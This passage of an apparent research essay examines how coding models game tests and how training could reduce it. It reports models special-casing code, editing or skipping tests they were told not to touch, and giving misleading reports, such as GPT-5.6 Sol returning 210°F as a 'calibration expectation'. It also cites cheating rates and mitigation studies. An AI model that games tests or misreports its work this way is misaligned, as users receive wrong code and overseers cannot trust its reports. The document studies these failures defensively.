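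A skip marker leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge whether the skip is legitimate. The reviewer also has to run the test, read the ticket and know who is allowed to skip it. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *EPISTEME*, a shell command that comments out one line of a test file. The command is the same whether the agent is trying an experiment or switching off an assertion it can't satisfy.

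### Fix the code or silence the warning

CodeCureAgent makes a similar decision when it investigates a code checker's warning and then fixes or suppresses it. Joos and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, answer three questions about each warning: whether it was correct in this case, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a fix was possible without breaking anything. When suppressing a warning, the model was supposed to prefer a comment that silences one line over a marker that covers a whole method or class.

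The model's overall accuracy was 91.8%, but it was less accurate when it dismissed a warning as a false alarm. The researchers agreed with its judgment on 186 of the 191 warnings it considered real (97.4%), but on only 81 of the 100 it considered false alarms. Nearly one in five of those suppressions would have hidden a real problem. This error rate is the one to compare with evasive skips, although the model had no evident reason to hide anything and was probably just wrong.

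Both figures are rough. One researcher did most of the labeling and read the model's reasoning while doing so, which may have encouraged agreement. The sample also had one warning from each of 291 rules, so it doesn't reflect how often each kind of warning occurs. A newer model might well do better.

Failing tests may be harder to judge, since each rule in a code checker comes with documentation and many tests don't. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests meant to reject faulty bug fixes. Of these tests, 61.9% failed on the developers' correct fixes, so those tests were wrong. A model also read tests and decided whether each would catch a particular faulty fix. Running the tests could settle 61 of the cases in which it said yes, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Even among tests that accepted the correct fix, it was wrong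 in 16 of 42. So where possible, running code is a better way to decide whether a test was right to fail than asking a model to read the test.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

To build *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter tests from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench. They made two versions of each task. Applied to `total`, these would be:

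```python
# one-off: the expected value is wrong
assert total(3, 4) == 13

# conflicting: no single answer satisfies both
assert total(3, 4) == 12
assert total(3, 4) == 13
```

For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the unrepaired code and on the developer's fix, and discarded any that passed on either. This left 349 tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks did not get this check.

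On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rates were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where the models had no tools, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones.

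Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, but not from writing special cases into the code. When models could stop and ask for a human, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

These results are only indirect evidence about evasive skips, because the altered tests are wrong, whereas an evasive skip hides a valid failure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a test for the machine-learning library scikit-learn and explained in a comment why it could not hold as written. The explanation seems to be correct, and the edit probably undid the researchers' alteration. It still broke the rules, because the model had no authority to edit tests. Special-casing the code to pass a wrong test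 is worse in one respect, because it makes the program wrong.

A plausible reason can also fool a reviewer. One task was to make Django, a web framework, stop relying on outdated names for its database settings, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and cited "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, an older model that was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

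### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to current models

The best-known early account of test gaming is in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's early 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks. In a section called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", Anthropic reported that the model occasionally returned the expected values directly and sometimes edited the tests to match its output. It typically added a special case only after several general solutions had failed.

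The model often, but not always, labeled the special case in a comment. This fits the idea that models learned the habit from developers who admit their shortcuts, but it is weak evidence because models comment all kinds of code.

Later system cards treat the problem as a form of reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes an evaluation on impossible tasks. The company later corrected the figures it had published for that evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still mentions cases of the model cheating on tasks and making up research results. According to R&D World, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any earlier public model, and could not measure its abilities.

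Companies test their models in different ways, so their system cards are hard to compare. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same 20 small Python tasks, three times each. Four of the five tests in each task matched the instructions and the fifth contradicted them. In the prompt, they told the model not to change the test file and that the task would be accepted only if all the tests passed.

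| Family | Last version before July 2026 | Cheated | Latest version tested | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Haiku 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4 Argon | 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% |
| Kimi | K2.6 | 83% | K3.1 Pro | 90% |

Programming skill alone doesn't explain why some models cheated less, since the code passed the four correct tests in about 98% of honest attempts and 99% of dishonest ones. General alignment scores don't reliably predict cheating either. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most alignment measures, but Sonnet 5 cheated on these tasks about as often (80%, against 73% for Sonnet 4.6).

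The drop happened too quickly to have been caused by changes in public code, and it is weak evidence of where the habit first came from. Some newer models may also have recognized the tasks as tests and behaved better than they otherwise would have.

A model that never cheats on one set of tasks may still cheat on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in its 60 attempts at the small Python tasks. But in *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave it impossible tasks based on LiveCodeBench, and it cheated in 39 of 180 attempts (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All 39 were on one-off tasks, where a single special case is enough to pass the tests.

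These models didn't need repeated failures to cheat, either. Ghosh collected 55 cases of cheating by the three models, and in 16 of them the special case was in the model's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. The model could see the contradiction by reading the test, so these cases look less like a developer giving up after a long struggle.

### Knowing and doing

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compares models' stated choices with their behavior. Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that the test suite would show as passing. Answering as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases.

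The researchers then gave the models the coding tasks with one contradictory test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never chosen a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, cheated in 86% of its coding attempts. Kimi K3 had also never chosen a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, and it cheated in 69% of its attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash had chosen two shortcuts and cheated in every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas and never cheated on the coding tasks.

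The models rarely cheated because they were confused. In 97% of the 467 dishonest attempts, they recognized in their reasoning that the test contradicted the instructions, and in 34% they called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Only 30% of the final reports clearly explained the conflict. In one task, the faulty test required 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that returned 210 and told the user that it had preserved a "calibration expectation".

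The cheating stopped when the prompt included one more sentence, an instruction to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave the test failing and report the problem. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts, and in all but one they left the faulty test failing and reported it. The original prompt called for both correct code and passing tests without specifying which took priority, so some of the cheating may have come from a poor choice between conflicting instructions rather than a settled willingness to deceive.

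Whether models disclose cheating depends on how researchers ask. In Ghosh's experiment, all 55 final reports he requested mentioned the special case, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases when he didn't request a report. Bobadilla and colleagues required a reason for every action, and the reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of 49 dishonest runs by Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3. In three of the other five, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that described the problem but not the edit.

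Models recognise cheating less reliably in other kinds of work. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating on cybersecurity tasks, such as attacking systems outside the exercise. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Ozer and Nti also recorded some of the reasons for skipping tests that models gave when told to imagine human impulses such as stress and fear. Qwen wrote "It's one rare edge case. I'll fix it later", and in another answer skipping a test was "a widely accepted practice". The researchers think the models probably learned such excuses from human text. The excuses sound like developers' comments, but they are also what one would expect from a model asked to play a stressed human, so they don't show that the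 same excuses lead models to game tests.

No study seems to have tested directly whether models can tell legitimate skips from evasive ones. In the dilemmas, the shortcut was always wrong, so a model that objected to every skip would get a perfect score, even though it would wrongly reject the platform skip. A better test would use pairs of skips with the same marker and stated reason, where the reason is true for only one of them. The model could run the tests and read the tickets before deciding. Researchers would then give it tasks it could pass with an evasive skip.

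If the model labeled the skips correctly but still wrote evasive ones, confusion about what developers meant could not be the main cause. If it mislabeled them, it may have learned from human code that a skip marker with a short excuse is a normal response to any failure. Running the same test on a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would help show whether reward had changed the model's judgment or only its behavior.

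## Filtering or relabeling test-weakening code

Before reinforcement learning starts, companies that train coding models can remove evasive skips and other test-weakening changes from the human code in their training data, keep them but label them as poor practice, or add examples of honest responses to failing tests. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from work on other behaviors.

### Removing the code

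To filter a corpus, a company would:

1. find the tests, and the changes to tests, with the same searches that would count them
2. have a classifier judge whether each skip, deletion or loosened assertion is evasive
3. remove whatever the classifier flags and put ordinary test code in its place
4. check samples of the removed and remaining files by hand

Mistakes are costly because evasive skips are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 test files has one, and the filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of sound files. In a million test files:

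| | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with an evasive skip | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Sound files | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The filter removes about 21 sound test files for each evasive one. The rough estimates for StarCoder2's training files imply that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 29 test files has an evasive skip. The same filter would remove about 105 sound files for each evasive one if the rate were 1 in 5,000, and fewer than one if it were 1 in 29.

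Losing 2% of sound test files would hardly matter if the losses were random, but a classifier is most likely to confuse legitimate skips with evasive ones. If 3% of test files contain a skip, as in the middle estimate, a million files include about 29,000 whose skips are all legitimate. If all of the filter's roughly 20,000 mistakes fell on those files, it would remove 69% of them. A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate on legitimate skips alone. If that rate were 2%, the filter would remove only 580 of these files, along with the 950 that have evasive skips.

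### How much filtering could achieve

Removing flawed human code from the training data cut flawed output by nearly two-thirds in the experiment by Improta and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a smaller effect from removing text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The share of test scenarios in which models chose the misaligned option fell from 45% to 31%. But neither experiment followed the filtering with training that rewards the unwanted behavior, as reinforcement learning with weak tests does.

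That reward makes partial removal much less useful. If filtering had cut Qwen3-4B's 0.09% base rate by two-thirds, its run of 51,200 rollouts would still have contained about 15 attempts to replace the tests, and the reward could have reinforced those attempts. Filtering might delay test gaming but probably wouldn't prevent it in an environment that rewards it.

### What a filtered model would lose

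A model trained on few legitimate skips might try to run a Windows-only test on Linux, or rewrite working code when a test fails only because a database is unavailable. It could still learn from documentation what skip markers do, but it would have fewer examples of when developers use them well.

A model trained on filtered code might also be worse at recognizing evasion. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with harmful text. The researchers trained small models on different data, trained them further on math problems, and then measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 43.8% for one trained on only the safest text. The researchers think the second model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text that explained its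 dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports that models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned after later training than models trained on the ordinary amount. Training on descriptions of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress later.

Companies also use models to review other models' code. A reviewer has to recognize evasive skips, so filtering out examples of them could make a model worse at review. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a similar concern that removing text on AI misalignment could make a model less helpful for alignment research. It suggests training a separate version for that research under stricter safeguards. A company could likewise keep an unfiltered model for code review.

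### Keeping the code under a label

A company can also leave the weakened tests in the corpus and label them:

```python
# practice: hides a failure
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky, look at after release")
def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12
```

The model learns to predict such a skip after the label. When people use the model, the prompt omits the label or replaces it with one for good practice, so the model should be less likely to write the skip.

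Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested filtering and labeling on Python code that broke the language's style guide. For labeling, a style checker scored each line, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. They then started the model's output with the "good" marker. Both methods reduced style violations, and filtering reduced them more. Labeling worked better on the other two tasks, avoiding offensive text and avoiding personal information. The effect on ability was mixed. The filtered code model's output was less similar to a stronger model's than the labeled model's was, but the filtered model solved more programming problems when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

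The style experiment is the closest match to test-weakening code, but a program can spot a style violation from the text alone. A classifier with the error rates above would put 21 of every 22 "hides a failure" labels on sound files, although those files would stay in the corpus. The model might learn from these labels that "hides a failure" means "contains a skip", and avoid legitimate skips too when the label is absent.

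Labels seem to work better if the model sees them early. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful text during pretraining, and could then steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the marker. Their models complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% when the researchers added the marker only in fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting interventions midway through pretraining was safest for ordinary use, while starting them at the beginning was safest with steering.

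A label can also keep a habit that reward has strengthened from appearing when the label is absent. In the arithmetic game, Khalifa added a sentence about passing the test to the training prompts, and two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with that sentence in the prompt but almost never after it was removed. That label was in the prompt during reinforcement learning, whereas a label in the pretraining corpus would come much earlier and might have less effect.

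### Adding honest responses

A company can leave the existing code as it is and add examples of what a developer or model should do when a test fails. If the function `total` adds instead of multiplying, the example should correct it and leave the test alone. If the test wrongly expects 13, the example should leave the test failing and report that it contradicts the specification.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides evidence that such examples should include reasons. The researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where blackmail or sabotage would help them reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. An example about a failing test should therefore probably explain that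 skipping it would hide a wrong price from the shop's customers.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behavior. But the researchers don't believe these methods would reduce the risk that a model learns to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Jose and Stastny cite another study in which the effects of such training often did not survive later training.

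The examples can be added late in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that saw documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training had a misalignment rate of 15.2% after further training, close to the 13.2% for models that saw them throughout. Honest responses could therefore be added to an existing model with fairly little extra training.

### Xiaomi's corrected examples

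Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar approach with a large coding model. In early experiments, Xiaomi noticed that its MiMo model tended to reward hack, and it turned those cases into examples for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In each example, MiMo reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step, and continues the task as specified. The original mistake remains recognizable alongside the correction.

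Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment, but gives no figure and no comparison with a model trained without them. The cases it shows involve copying published fixes rather than weakening tests. In one, the model had to fix a bug in pytest and installed a newer version to read the solution.

The company made several other changes to prevent hacking:

- It removed leftover build files and later commits that could reveal the solution, and blocked network access to published fixes.
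- It had a "hack agent" search the training environments for weaknesses, and repaired and retested them until the agent found no more.
- It audited the model's attempts during training, and a grading model reduced the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout reinforcement learning. This is a good result for the measures combined, but it doesn't show how much the corrected examples contributed. The figure also excludes hacks that the checks missed.

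### When clean examples strengthen a bad habit

Adding good examples can strengthen a label's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a grading criterion, each paired with a prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, misalignment rose to 15.7% under the grading prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

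The likely reason is that the original data always paired the same kind of task with the same prompt, so the model couldn't learn which of them went with the bad behavior. The honest examples had the same kind of task but a different prompt, which pointed to the grading prompt as the cue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified model, where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present:

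*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. With 5,000 bad examples and the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 3% without clean examples and 76% with 100,000 closely matched ones.

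This partly helps a company that labels evasive skips, because the behavior stays tied to the label. But a prompt that only resembled the original also raised misalignment, to 9.5%. Coding tasks often tell a model to make the tests pass, and that instruction might be similar enough to a label about test gaming to bring the behavior back.

Adding honest examples could accidentally teach a model when to skip tests. For example, if the evasive skips often mention a release and the added repairs never do, the model could learn to skip tests when a release is near. Using repairs from the same projects and under the same deadlines would reduce this risk. The company should also test the combined data, since the bad examples looked nearly harmless when Clarke and colleagues tested them alone. Their language experiments only fine-tuned small models, so the effect may differ in pretraining.

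### Repairing the reward

A company can also fix the training environment, which works regardless of where the habit came from. For skipped tests, the scoring script can restore the original test files and require every test on a fixed list to run and pass. If the list includes only tests that pass on the scoring machine with the developer's fix, legitimate platform skips don't affect the score. An attempt that skips a required test then gets no reward, and GRPO makes such attempts less likely whenever another attempt at the same task succeeds.

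The evidence for this approach is more direct. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, restricting access to files and protecting the evaluation cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Those models were already trained, so the result shows that the restrictions blocked exploits, not that the models had become less likely to attempt them. Jose and Stastny also trained models in a version of their environment with its known loopholes closed, and those models did not develop the wider misalignment seen in models that learned to hack.

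Better grading can discourage shortcuts that still pass the tests. Xiaomi compared training with and without a grading model that ranked passing solutions by quality. Models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed configuration to suit the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the task. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

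Repairs can introduce new mistakes. Rajan found that most of the tests a model wrote to catch faulty fixes also rejected the correct ones. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method that uses successful exploits to guide each repair, then checks that an honest solution can still pass. Worked examples used for fine-tuning also need checking. Rajan ran 873 attempts from one model's fine-tuning data, and 19.4% passed their tests even though the code behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the bug report described. A company that repaired only its reinforcement learning tasks would still train its model on such examples.

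Even a well-repaired training environment covers only its own tasks. Users often give a model tests it can edit and no protected copy to check against, so any remaining tendency to skip tests could still cause harm. Honest examples may help most in these cases, because no reward there favors skipping tests.
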